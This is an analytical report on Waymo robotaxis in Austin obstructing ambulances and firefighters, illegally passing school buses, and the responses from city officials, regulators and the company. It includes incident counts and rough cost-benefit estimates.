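Shrivastava argues that Waymo makes the roads safer overall, so a bad incident should not count for too much. The premise that Waymo's cars crash less per mile is about as well established as anything in this dispute, but it is not enough on its own to support the argument.

The case for Waymo assumes that its miles replace miles that people would otherwise have driven. A trip that would not otherwise have happened adds some risk, even in a safer car. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes, but this is the wrong test because the effect depends on how much human driving each Waymo mile displaces. With an injury-crash rate 82% below the human one, Waymo reduces injuries as long as 100 of its miles displace more than 18 human ones.

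It almost certainly meets that standard in Austin. Riders there request an ordinary car through Uber, and if a Waymo had not come, a human driver usually would have. That driver would also have driven some miles without a passenger. Some riders might otherwise have walked or taken a bus, but the benefit would disappear only if most riders would have done so.

A bigger gap in the argument is that crash counts leave out delays to ambulances. The car on Nueces Street was not in a collision, so the incident does not appear in Waymo's crash figures. Those figures do include a stopped car if another vehicle hits it, and the evidence on that narrow risk is reassuring. IIHS found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars somewhat less often than human-driven ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

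Waymo also argues that its crash rates could not be so low unless its cars could handle many of the challenging situations that people handle. This reasoning holds for situations where a mistake causes a collision, but not for those where the mistake is stopping. A car that stops whenever it is unsure will have few crashes, but it may also block more streets.

None of this means that the delays outweigh the injuries avoided. In principle, both can be measured on the same scale, and a rough calculation shows what information is needed to compare them.

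Waymo's service prevents about three serious-injury crashes a year in Austin if each mile its cars drive replaces one human-driven mile, and about 1.5 if it replaces only half a mile. This estimate assumes that the cars now drive 20 million miles a year in the city. Waymo's total for Austin was 10.7 million miles in April, a figure that probably dates from the end of 2025, and 21.1 million by the end of June 2026. Human drivers on the same streets have 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.01 for Waymo across all its cities.

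The harm from a delayed ambulance depends on how often the patient is critical enough for minutes to matter, how long the delay lasts, and how much each minute raises the risk of death or lasting harm. No one has published these numbers for Waymo's obstructions. The values below are assumptions, one set favorable to the company and one unfavorable.

| Quantity | Favorable to Waymo | Unfavorable |
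|---|---|---|
| Serious-injury crashes prevented per year | 3 | 1.5 |
| Share of delayed ambulances with a time-critical patient | 10% | 25% |
| Average delay | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Added risk of death or lasting harm per minute, for those patients | 2 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Expected serious harms per delayed ambulance | 0.004 | 0.0625 |
| Delayed ambulances per year that would cancel the benefit | 750 | 24 |

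The fifth row is the product of the three rows above it, and the last row is the first divided by the fifth. The calculation counts one serious-injury crash as equal to one death or case of lasting harm from delay. It leaves out delays to fire engines and police, and the 20 to 55 injury crashes of any severity that Waymo would prevent in Austin each year on the same assumptions.

Waymo would have to delay two ambulances a day to cancel the benefit on the favorable values, which is implausible, but only one every two weeks on the unfavorable values. The Austin AV dashboard, the city's public count of reported incidents, had 248 entries from 2023 to April 2026, according to the Austin Chronicle. Those cover all companies and include collisions, near misses and stalled cars, so delayed ambulances are probably a small fraction. The reports are unverified, and some delays may never reach the dashboard.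 Even so, the injuries avoided probably outweigh the delays by a wide margin in an ordinary year.

Delays can do more harm at a mass shooting, because so many of the patients are critical. Suppose the cars at Sixth and Guadalupe held up four ambulances for four minutes each, every ambulance was carrying a critically injured patient, and each minute added two percentage points of risk. The expected harm would be 0.32 of a death or lasting injury, or between a tenth and a fifth of the service's yearly benefit in Austin. That figure is far too high if the ambulances were empty, as they may have been. But this is the kind of event that worries Austin's first responders, and it is easy to miss in averages.

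Dispatch records could replace most of the guesses by showing how many ambulances met a stopped Waymo, how long each was delayed and how sick the patients were. A fair comparison would also need the same figures for human drivers, who also double-park, freeze at the sound of a siren and block intersections. Only the delays Waymo causes beyond what human drivers would have caused over the same miles should count against it. Neither Waymo's safety data nor the IIHS study includes this comparison.

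If the calculation came out heavily in Waymo's favor, that would be a good reason to keep its cars on Austin's streets, but it would not justify ignoring the delays, because the lower crash rate does not depend on them. Keeping the cars 1,000 feet from a shooting for an hour would cost Waymo a few fares and would not worsen its crash record.

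## The case made by Austin's first responders and council

On 11 March 2026, ten days after the shooting, five members of Austin's city council sent Waymo an open letter. FOX 7 Austin listed the signatories as Mayor Pro Tem José "Chito" Vela and the leaders of the two committees that held the April hearing: José Velásquez and Krista Laine of Public Safety, and Paige Ellis and Zo Qadri of Mobility. They wrote that "every second matters" and called it "unacceptable" that emergency personnel had to turn away from an active response to move a driverless car.

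The members invited Waymo to a public meeting on 29 April to discuss the incident and how to improve coordination with the city's police, firefighters and ambulance crews. They wrote that "a collaborative discussion" would help keep emergency response "swift, safe, and unobstructed", according to Axios. Ellis told FOX 7 Austin that Waymo had been "very collaborative when they first launched in Austin" and hoped it would be again. Qadri wanted the meeting to lead to regular coordination rather than be "a one-time conversation".

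Waymo was already talking to the city in private, and told FOX 7 Austin that it had met more than a dozen city representatives that Monday, probably 9 March, two days before the letter. The council members wanted residents to hear the answers too. Ellis said constituents "deserve to hear directly from the companies that are impacting their neighborhoods", FOX 7 reported in April. Laine agreed that private talks were important but thought the public should also hear the discussion.

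Across the letter and the hearing, Austin's officials complained that the cars endanger emergency responses, that they take up first responders' time, and that Waymo avoids public questions. ATCEMS found that the car on Nueces Street harmed no patients, but that finding applies only to the first complaint and only to one night.

### Danger at emergency scenes

Police Lieutenant William White told the committees about manual traffic control, in which an officer's hand signals override lights and signs. Officers use it at emergency scenes, road closures and large events. The Austin Chronicle quoted White as saying the cars were "complying more with traffic signals than they are with the officers". This is dangerous because a car that obeys a green light may drive into a lane an officer has just cleared for an ambulance.

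White dated the problem to July 2023, referring to autonomous vehicles in general. Waymo had not yet started test rides for its current Austin service, and the firefighters' reports from that period concern Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since shut down. Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023) described two of these reports. On 9 September 2023, a suspected drunk driver hit a Cruise car, which had to be towed because the company's employees could not switch it to manual mode. Four days later, five Cruise cars got stuck among people and traffic at East 12th and Trinity streets, an intersection closed to help a concert crowd leave. Fire officials wrote that a call to Cruise's line for first responders, which made a manual takeover possible, was "not fast, but it worked."

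White's date therefore doesn't show that Waymo has ignored this problem for three years. But the jam at East 12th and Trinity closely resembles the one at Sixth and Guadalupe two and a half years later, though the cars came from different companies and ran different software. Robotaxis in general seem to have trouble with crowds and closed streets, and Austin's responders had already seen this trouble before Waymo entered the city. Waymo's November 2026 recall over police hand signals shows that its own cars still had a related fault.

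Fire Battalion Chief Matthew Holmes described a different kind of incident from October 2025, in which a Waymo entered a fire scene and backed over a hose line. Firefighters then filled the hose with pressurized water, and the car was stuck on top of it. Holmes said this was "obviously compromising firefighter tactics and firefighter safety".

The hose incident is in some ways more worrying than the blocked ambulance. An ambulance can often take another street, as the one on Nueces did, but firefighters inside a burning building depend on the water in their hose, and a car parked on it can restrict the flow or damage the line. The Chronicle did not report that the crew lost water or that anyone was hurt. The city's avoidance zones may not have prevented the incident, because officials send those alerts when they expect many first responders, and an ordinary fire may not qualify. At smaller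 scenes without an alert, the car has to recognize the fire engine and the hose on its own.

First responders also told the committees about cars driving through flooded roads and train barricades, according to Texas Public Radio. These mistakes mainly endanger passengers, but the same departments could also have to rescue them. Qadri said the concerns applied to every AV operator in Austin and that the council had contacted the others the week before.

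Holmes said the fire department had offered to lay out hose lines, set up intersections and give hand signals so that Waymo could practice with its cars, but the company had "yet to take us up on that", FOX 7 Austin reported. These exercises would test how the cars respond to firefighters, whereas the training Waymo often mentions teaches first responders how to deal with the cars. Waymo may run similar exercises on its own, and it told FOX 7 that it uses feedback from local partners to improve its emergency procedures. But its engineers may not think of everything that Austin's firefighters do with a hose, and an afternoon of testing would require little from the company.

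### A well-handled event or a warning

ATCEMS described the 1 March blockage on Nueces Street as a problem that its crews had prepared for and quickly solved, but other officials worried about future emergencies. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the Austin school district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that if something happened at a school, a car blocking first responders would be "the last thing that I would want". At the hearing, Ellis called a death a matter of "when" rather than "if", according to The Austin Chronicle.

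These views conflict less than they seem to, because ATCEMS was judging how one response turned out, while Pickford and Ellis were judging the risk of a worse one. Chief Robert Luckritz said at the 2 March press conference that ATCEMS had already contacted Waymo with its own concerns, and an ATCEMS commander, Roger Patterson, testified that the avoidance zone was too small.

Whether Ellis is right depends on how many ambulances the cars delay, and nobody has published that number. The rough assumptions used above to compare delays with crashes imply one death or lasting injury for every 16 to 250 delayed ambulances. At a hypothetical ten delayed ambulances a year in Austin, Waymo would cause serious harm about once every 19 months on the pessimistic estimate and once every 25 years on the optimistic one. A death is plausible if the service keeps growing and the cars don't improve, but it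 could be many years away. It might also be hard to recognize, because doctors can rarely attribute a death to a two-minute delay.

### Whether the cars are getting worse

First responders from Austin and San Francisco also complained to NHTSA at a private meeting in March 2026. The technology magazine WIRED obtained a recording of the meeting and published its report on 29 April, the day of the Austin hearing.

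Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* summarized the WIRED report. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told the regulators that responders were seeing "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon". According to Jalopnik, officials from San Francisco and Austin thought that the cars' behavior and Waymo's handling of emergencies had gotten worse. They described cars freezing at emergency scenes and waits of up to three minutes to reach someone at the company. Jalopnik names only Carroll, so its summary does not show which Austin officials complained.

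Jalopnik also mistakenly placed the March shooting in San Francisco instead of Austin. It then reported that Waymo told WIRED it had contacted San Francisco officials after the ambulance incident to set up clearer lines of communication, so Waymo may well have been talking about Austin. Either way, better communication would address the waits but wouldn't stop the vehicles from freezing.

The claim that the cars are getting worse matters because much of Waymo's case depends on its cars steadily improving. It is also the hardest of the officials' claims to check. Carroll gave no failure rate in the remarks Jalopnik quoted, and the cars could seem worse because there are more of them. Waymo's Austin fleet roughly tripled between mid-2025 and late April 2026, so even if each car had become half as likely to get in the way, responders would still have encountered about 50% more problems.

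But a larger fleet alone does not fit Carroll's wording very well, because she described faults that Waymo had fixed and that then came back. This does happen with software, since an update that improves one behavior can weaken another. She was also speaking to regulators in private, where she had less reason to exaggerate, although she did want them to act. Her claim is plausible but unproven. Waymo could test it by comparing the share of emergency scenes where its cars failed before and after each major update.

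NHTSA later supported the responders' broader complaint. In July, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* announced a public call to action over "a pattern of interference with first responders". In its letter to the companies, NHTSA called this "a recent, disturbing trend" and said it had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. This is good evidence that the problem was real and not confined to Austin. It is weaker evidence that the cars had gotten worse, because a growing industry would give the agency more cases to document even if they hadn't.

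### Using up first responders' time

The complaint about time is the best supported of the three, because it holds even if no patient was harmed. On Nueces Street, a police officer spent about a minute and a half contacting Waymo, getting into the car and driving it away. At Sixth and Guadalupe, police and firefighters spent several minutes signaling to the cars before contacting remote assistance. Ellis called that a poor use of police and medics' time in an emergency.

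San Francisco's officials had said the same in public. On 2 March, the day after the Austin shooting, the city's supervisors held a hearing about a power cut the previous December that had stalled more than 1,500 Waymos for at least two minutes each. One 911 dispatcher had spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, said that firefighters could not always reach the company by phone. Even when they got through, remote staff sometimes could not get the car moving, and the firefighters had to move it themselves. Carroll and other officials complained that this turned first responders into "default roadside assistance".

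For that night, the phrase overstates how often responders had to move cars. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 stalled cars and that first responders moved two. Jalopnik attributed about 60 removals to emergency services, but KQED's figures are more reliable because they came from a named Waymo spokesperson and KQED later updated its story to clarify this point. The bigger burden probably fell on dispatchers. A dispatcher on hold for most of an hour can do little else, and Carroll said that a surge of 911 calls can slow the answer to someone in real danger.

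Waymo could reply that safer cars save responders' time. On the assumptions used earlier, its cars prevent 20 to 55 injury crashes a year in Austin. If half of those crashes would have occupied one ambulance and one police car for an hour each, the service saves 20 to 55 hours a year. If first responders lost ten minutes to each of 150 stuck robotaxis, they would lose 25 hours. These are guesses, but they suggest that Waymo may not take up more of responders' time than it saves.

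This only partly answers the council. Ambulance and police services plan for ordinary crashes and can usually spare a crew. During a mass shooting, every nearby officer is needed at once, and an hour saved on another day doesn't help. Waymo's yearly average therefore has little bearing on the letter's subject, an officer who had to deal with a car a block and a half from a shooting.

### Answering in public

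Several people at the hearing took Waymo's absence as a sign that the company could not be held to account. Miriam Schoenfield of the Texas Streets Coalition said the absence "underscores the need for policy". Qadri had told Axios that if Waymo stayed away, the decision would "speak for itself".

Waymo had argued that a public forum was a poor place to go into details, but it sent representatives to the San Francisco hearing eight weeks earlier. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response program, told the supervisors that Waymo "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening", and Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, answered questions about remote assistance. San Francisco's government has little power over robotaxis either, because state agencies regulate them in California. Waymo had more reason to appear there, since San Francisco has its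 largest fleet and the blackout affected far more cars, but the hearing shows that it can discuss an emergency in public when it chooses to.

The San Francisco hearing also suggests that Austin's council might have gained less than its members hoped. KQED reported that Waymo's representatives largely dodged requests for firm commitments. Cooper could not say how many extra staff had been hired for surges, and would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" alerts to Waymo's software. Supervisor Myrna Melgar said afterward that the company "had no answers at all".

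Even so, San Franciscans learned from the hearing what their fire department asked for and that Waymo would not promise it. People in Austin don't have the same information, because what Waymo told their officials remains confidential.

The complaint about secrecy would be stronger if officials had been more open themselves. The public knows what responders told NHTSA in March only because someone leaked a recording. Austin could publish the dispatch times for the ambulances that the Waymos held up without waiting for the company. But officials did publicly describe the cars at Sixth and Guadalupe, which Waymo had not done.

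### What the city asked for

After the hearing, city staff and council members wanted the companies and the state to provide faster avoidance zones, better access to company data and a clearer way to cite driverless cars for violations, according to The Austin Chronicle.

Zones that take effect sooner would help most on a night like 1 March. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that its updated requirements for significant events now match or exceed the city's request. If so, Waymo has addressed the complaint about the zones' size, but not the one about how quickly they take effect. To check whether that has improved, the city would need Waymo to report, after each emergency, when the zone took effect.

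The request for data matters partly because the city currently relies on the unverified reports in its AV dashboard. It uses them to give the companies feedback, look for patterns and decide where streets need changes, according to slides from the City of Austin (2025). Company records would show the cases that nobody reported and protect Waymo from incorrect reports. Staff asked the companies to explain their disaster planning, join the city's emergency planning and meet regularly to discuss improvements. None of these requests would require Waymo to publish its software or hand over passengers' details.

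Officials want the state to let officers issue digital tickets more quickly, because a driverless car has no driver to take a ticket. Under the procedure in the 2025 slides, police can register a complaint with the court when a driverless car commits a traffic misdemeanor, and the city can cite cars for parking violations. Faster ticketing would help build an official record of violations, but tickets alone would probably not change much. The school district's police have issued Waymo at least 25 tickets, and Pickford told The Texas Tribune that the company paid each one on time while the violations continued.

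The city also wants the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to be able to restrict a company's operations immediately after a serious crash. As FOX 7 Austin described it, that power would not have applied on 1 March, because none of the Waymos crashed. A rule meant to prevent a repeat would also need to cover obstruction of first responders.

### Consumer Reports' demand for proof

Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for buyers' safety, went further than the council. In a statement printed by the San Antonio Current, Cooper Lohr, its senior policy analyst for transportation and safety, called the blocked ambulance "an unacceptable operational failure that could lead to additional lives lost". Lohr said that if a company's cars cannot handle flashing lights and sirens in a crisis, they are not ready for public roads and should come out of service until the company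 proves they can handle them.

The principle is reasonable because Waymo decides when its cars are ready, while the people who bear the risk of a delayed ambulance mostly aren't its customers and never agreed to take part in a trial. Ellis told FOX 7 Austin that people in Austin were "tired of being guinea pigs". Waymo also knows far more than anyone else about how its cars behave, so it makes sense to ask the company for the evidence.

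Lohr's statement does not specify what would count as proof. Waymo says its cars smoothly handle emergency vehicles at all hours, and that may be true of most encounters. No driver, human or automated, handles every encounter correctly, so a useful standard would need an acceptable failure rate and a way to measure it. Without these, Waymo could never show that it had passed, or it could pass a test it designed itself.

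If Waymo prevents between 1.5 and three serious-injury crashes a year in Austin, as estimated earlier, removing its cars would lead to about one more such crash every four to eight months. A pause of a few weeks to fix a known fault could easily be worth that risk. An open-ended pause probably would not be, unless the cars were delaying many more ambulances than anyone has reported.

A narrower version of Lohr's demand would keep most of the benefit. Waymo could continue carrying passengers while its cars took the tests that Holmes's department has offered to stage, with hoses, closed intersections and officers giving hand signals. Until the cars passed, Waymo would have to keep them well away from emergency scenes, and a city official could check its records to confirm that it had.

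## Was it an isolated failure or part of a pattern?

The Austin Chronicle reported that Council Member Zo Qadri told the April meeting the blocked ambulance was "not a one-off incident". Waymo usually answers that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Both can be right, since a fault can recur and still be rare. The disagreement is about how often the cars get in the way and whether they are improving.

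Minutes after a Waymo blocked the ambulance on Nueces Street on the night of 1 March, four or five others were stuck at Sixth and Guadalupe, which rules out a malfunction in a single car. The cars run the same driving software, so a scene that one can't handle may well stop others too. But a mass shooting is an extreme case, so that night is weak evidence of how the cars usually behave.

### How Austin counts incidents

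The Austin AV dashboard is the only long-running public count of these problems in the city. Transportation staff compile it from reports by other city departments, including police, fire and ambulance crews, and by residents who contact 311, the city's non-emergency line. According to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*, staff update it on Mondays, do not validate the reports, and leave out incidents posted only on social media.

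The dashboard totals quoted in the press differ because they cover different companies and periods. The earliest comes from Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024), which reported 73 complaints since July 2023, of which 53 concerned Cruise and only 19 concerned Waymo. Fire and police officials made 31 of the 73. The most recent full total in the press is the Chronicle's 248, from the end of April 2026. About two weeks later, Dallas Observer's *AI, take the wheel* gave a count for 2026 alone.

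| Date | Source | Reports | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | Axios | 73 | All companies since July 2023 |
| Early March 2026 | The Texas Tribune | 230 | All companies since 2023 |
| 9 March 2026 | Axios | 172 | Waymo since July 2024 |
| End of April 2026 | The Austin Chronicle | 248 | All companies since 2023 |
| Mid-May 2026 | Dallas Observer | 31 | All companies, 2026 only |

Waymo accounts for nearly all the growth in reports since late 2024. The total for all companies rose by 157 between December 2024 and early March 2026. Waymo had 172 reports from July 2024 onward, of which at most 19 could date from before the December count, so at least 153 of the increase came from Waymo. This is unsurprising because Cruise had left and Waymo had by far the largest driverless service in the city.

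Axios reported that 33.7% of the 172 Waymo incidents, or 58, were "safety issues". The other two-thirds could also include harmful incidents. According to The Texas Tribune, the dashboard also covers collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police directions. A car that held up an ambulance might therefore count as blocked traffic rather than a safety issue. None of these articles gives the number of reports that involved an ambulance or a fire engine.

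The dashboard also misses many collisions. In 2024 the city recorded two involving self-driving cars, while the Tribune found almost two dozen in federal data, which companies must supply. Many of the others were probably too minor for anyone to call 311. Waymo reported 60 crashes to federal regulators between June 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to Government Technology, and in about a third of its Austin collisions both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

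No federal rule of this kind covers a car that blocks an ambulance without touching it. City crews supply many of the reports on the dashboard, so the dashboard may capture these cases better than it captures minor bumps. But a paramedic who loses a minute to a stopped car and then treats a patient may not report the delay.

### Reports per month and per mile

The problem appears to have grown quickly, based on the raw totals. The city received about four reports a month from July 2023 to early December 2024, and between 10 and 11 a month over the next 15 months.

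That increase could have happened without any change in how well the cars drove. A fleet that drives twice as many miles should generate about twice as many reports. If residents also learn that they can complain through 311, and report one incident in five instead of one in ten, the count doubles again, to four times its original level.

Publicity can have the same effect. The dashboard gained 18 reports in the eight weeks between early March and the end of April, compared with at most 13 in the nine weeks before. More people may have reported incidents after seeing the video, and officials may have entered several reports about the night of the shooting, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

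Dividing by miles removes the effect of the growing fleet. Waymo had driven 10.7 million miles without a human driver in Austin by the end of 2025. The total was 15.8 million by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo, and 21.1 million by the end of June. So the cars drove about half as far in the first three months of 2026 as in all the time before.

The other counts imply that there were between 217 and 230 reports by the end of 2025. The lower figure is the April total minus the 31 reports in 2026, and the upper figure is the Tribune's count from early March. There were therefore 144 to 157 new reports between 10 December 2024 and the end of 2025.

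| Period | New reports, all companies | Per month | Waymo's driverless miles | Reports per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 to end of 2025 | 144 to 157 | 11 to 12 | About 10.2 million | 14 to 15 |
| January to mid-May 2026 | 31 | About 7 | About 7.7 million | About 4 |

Reports per mile fell by roughly 70%. This figure comes from dividing reports about all companies by Waymo's miles alone, which slightly overstates Waymo's rate in both periods. The 2025 mileage also relies on an estimate that Waymo drove about half a million miles before that year, but even a large error in that estimate would barely change the result.

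Dividing by the number of cars gives a similar result. Waymo had about 100 cars in Austin in mid-2025 and 300 in late April 2026. Government Technology put the fleet at 200 around the time of the shooting, which suggests it was smaller that night than in late April. On these numbers, reports fell from roughly ten a month for every 100 cars in 2025 to about three in early 2026. Waymo doesn't appear to publish a ride count for Austin, but miles are a better measure than rides because an empty car can also block a street.

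The size of the fall depends heavily on one newspaper's reading of the dashboard in May. Without that reading, the rate still fell by nearly half, from about 11 reports per million miles up to early March (157 reports over about 13.8 million miles) to about six in the following eight weeks (18 reports over about 3.1 million miles).

Better driving is only one possible reason for the fall. Waymo's service area more than tripled in the year to April 2026, so more of its driving probably took place on quiet streets, with fewer people to obstruct and fewer witnesses. Residents may also have reported less as they got used to the cars. But for that to explain the whole fall from 14 or 15 to four, they would have had to become less than a third as likely to report each incident, in months when the cars were getting heavy news coverage. Waymo's driving therefore probably improved at least somewhat.

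This is evidence against the claim by officials in San Francisco and Austin that the cars were getting worse, at least for everyday problems in Austin. It is much weaker evidence about emergency scenes, which make up such a small share of the miles that the cars could get worse at them without changing the overall rate much.

### The missing figures for human drivers

Human drivers also block ambulances. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of those cases for Austin or any other city where Waymo operates, so it is unclear whether Waymo's cars do this more often.

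Researchers can compare the crashes of driverless cars and human drivers because police and state agencies have recorded crashes for decades, but the comparison still takes a lot of work. IIHS removed hundreds of duplicate records from the companies' federal crash reports. It then dropped cases such as those where the automation was off or no real crash had happened, which together came to about a quarter of the reported crashes. Companies also report minor crashes more fully than ordinary drivers do. This difference in reporting would be greater for obstructions, because a driver who blocks an ambulance for 30 seconds usually leaves no record, whereas a driverless car with a company's name on it is easy to identify and report.

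The dashboard cannot show whether Waymo is better or worse than human drivers at letting ambulances through. An ambulance crew with a forward-facing camera could answer much of this question by counting every vehicle that failed to give way over a few months and noting which had no driver. Waymo's share of those failures could then be compared with its share of the traffic.

### School buses and the limits of a software fix

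The best documented test of whether Waymo can fix a known fault involves school buses. From the start of the school year in August 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past Austin school buses that had stopped, with red lights flashing and stop arms out, to let children on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these buses and stay stopped.

By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 such passes. In one, a car went by "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student was still in the road. According to the district's letter to Waymo, quoted by Government Technology, the car then continued through a crosswalk and an intersection where every other vehicle had stopped. No car hit a child in any of the Austin cases.

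#### What went wrong in the software

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its formal notice to NHTSA, attributes the problem to how its cars avoid holding up what the company calls priority vehicles, which include city buses and school buses. A car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and then drive on to clear the road.

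This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. The fault appeared with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what others on the road intend to do and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Officials complained to NHTSA about backsliding at emergency scenes, not around school buses, but the school bus fault shows that an update can make the cars worse at something they previously did better.

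Waymo found the problem fairly quickly. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went past. Engineers identified the cause in October, while looking into a rise in such events. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. All the affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November, the last of them eight weeks after the first known case.

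But Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and the filing does not limit them to Austin. The district had counted 19 passes in Austin alone, so at least seven of those either had another cause or did not lead to a citation that Waymo linked to the fault. NHTSA already thought similar earlier cases were likely when it opened its first investigation in October, after a Waymo passed a school bus in the Atlanta area.

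#### The request to stop at school hours

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off students. Travis Pickford of the district's police told the Tribune that Waymo refused at a meeting in November and at first denied that its cars were a threat to students. On 24 November, the federal regulator NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

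Waymo's recall over illegal school bus passing did not change how its cars drove, because Waymo had finished updating them more than three weeks before it filed the recall on 10 December 2025. The filing did put the fault on the public record. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), from early December, reports that Waymo said it believed its recent fixes were enough and that it would not suspend service.

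Pickford said Waymo issued the November update after meeting with the district. Waymo's own chronology dates the decision to 30 October, before any November meeting, so the district's complaints probably didn't cause that fix.

The district's request for a pause seems reasonable for the weeks when nobody knew whether the update had worked. Waymo would have lost some busy hours on school days, but the pause could have been short, ending once the updated cars had handled a few hundred stopped buses correctly. The case against a pause is that human drivers would have carried many of Waymo's passengers, and human drivers also pass stopped school buses.

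#### After the update

CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports that the violations continued after Waymo began its updates, with five in November and another on 1 December. Some of the cars in the November cases may not have had the fix yet, which weakens those cases as evidence against it. The December violation came two weeks after Waymo said every car had the fix.

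Two more followed in January, and a person was partly responsible for one of them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, reconstructed that incident from video. Its report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is preliminary, and the agency may still revise it.

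At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, a road with two lanes in each direction, to pick up students. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

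The software fix could not have prevented this on its own. The car had stopped correctly and requested remote help, and the agent answered incorrectly. But a car that could reliably recognize a school bus with flashing lights at close range in clear daylight would not have needed help. The second January case, two days later, involved a bus on a special-needs route, and the NTSB has not yet explained it.

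The same video also shows human drivers in the same situation. Six vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. Five of them were not Waymos, and four passed while the Waymo was standing still. One stop is little evidence about human drivers in general, but it weakens the assumption that a person would have done better that morning.

By early March the district's police had issued at least 25 tickets. If these correspond to the passes the district documented, violations fell from about six a month to about two a month after late November, allowing for the winter break, even though the fleet was growing. The update seems to have prevented many violations, but not all of them.

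"The Waymos were not learning," Pickford told the Tribune, adding that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because it treats a whole fleet as one driver. In early 2026 Waymo's Austin fleet drove about 1.7 million miles a month, as much as 1,700 people who each drive 1,000 miles. If 25 of those people had each received one ticket, none of them would be a repeat offender. The district could properly compare Waymos with human drivers, since its bus cameras photograph every vehicle that passes illegally.

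Pickford is right, however, about the more important point that Waymo can change every car at once, while a ticket corrects only one driver. That is supposed to be a main advantage of the technology. When the same violation continues after a fleet-wide update, the company has fixed either the wrong thing or only part of the problem.

#### NHTSA's recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether an earlier recall had fixed the defect. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents it had identified came after November 2025, when Waymo said the remedy was complete. NHTSA will also examine what caused these later incidents.

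The timing of the incidents alone cannot show that the update failed. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the last car received the update, and Waymo probably drove 20 to 30 million miles nationwide in that time. In the first half of 2026, it drove about 92 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Austin. So even if the update had made violations two-thirds less likely per mile, more than half of all the incidents could still have come after it.

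Measuring how much the update helped would require the number of incidents before and after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA's public filing does not give the total, and stresses that opening a query is not a finding against the company. The agency has established that the update did not solve the problem, since more than a few incidents followed it.

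Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. If this is accurate, it is the best news in the case. At the winter's rate of two a month, Austin alone would have produced about ten citations over the roughly five months of school in that period, and luck would not explain a drop to zero. However, a citation requires someone to record the car and issue the ticket, so some incidents may have gone uncited.

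On this evidence, Waymo does fix known faults, but slowly and not always at the first attempt. It declared this fault solved in November 2025 but was still getting tickets the following winter. Waymo says it has since improved its avoidance zones, but given this record, it would be a mistake to accept that until the zones have worked in another large emergency.

Waymo has also had a smaller, persistent problem in Austin with stopping in tow-away zones. Popa (2026), in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*, counted 64 fines for this by late July, part of a total of $9,325 in parking fines. Tow-away zones are fixed, and Waymo could mark them on its maps, so these mistakes should be much easier to prevent than a wrong turn near a shooting. The fines may be too small for Waymo to make preventing them a priority.

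### Emergency scenes since March

Waymo's cars have continued to obstruct first responders in other cities. The clearest later case is the Dallas gas explosion in June 2026, where an officer had to drive a Waymo out of the way, as an officer had on Nueces Street. The two cases happened three months apart in cities with different street layouts, so something peculiar to downtown Austin cannot explain both.

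The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* listed the Dallas case alongside the six manual takeovers that TechCrunch had found through March. It also reported that Waymo's cars stalled and caught fire during fireworks on 4 July. Those incidents were of a different kind, but they also happened among crowds, smoke and blocked streets.

In mid-2026, CNN published the widest survey of incidents. According to SFist, its reporters found hundreds of them in government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and videos on social media. Waymo's cars had entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, driven into floodwater and interfered with emergency crews. Many of the complaints came from San Francisco.

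CNN also described a burden on first responders that doesn't involve blocked roads. When a passenger does not get out at the end of a ride, Waymo's staff sometimes ask the police to check on them, and officers have found drunk riders asleep in the back seat. A taxi driver would usually wake the passenger, so the lack of a driver creates extra work for the police. Waymo told CNN that it had cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than 50%.

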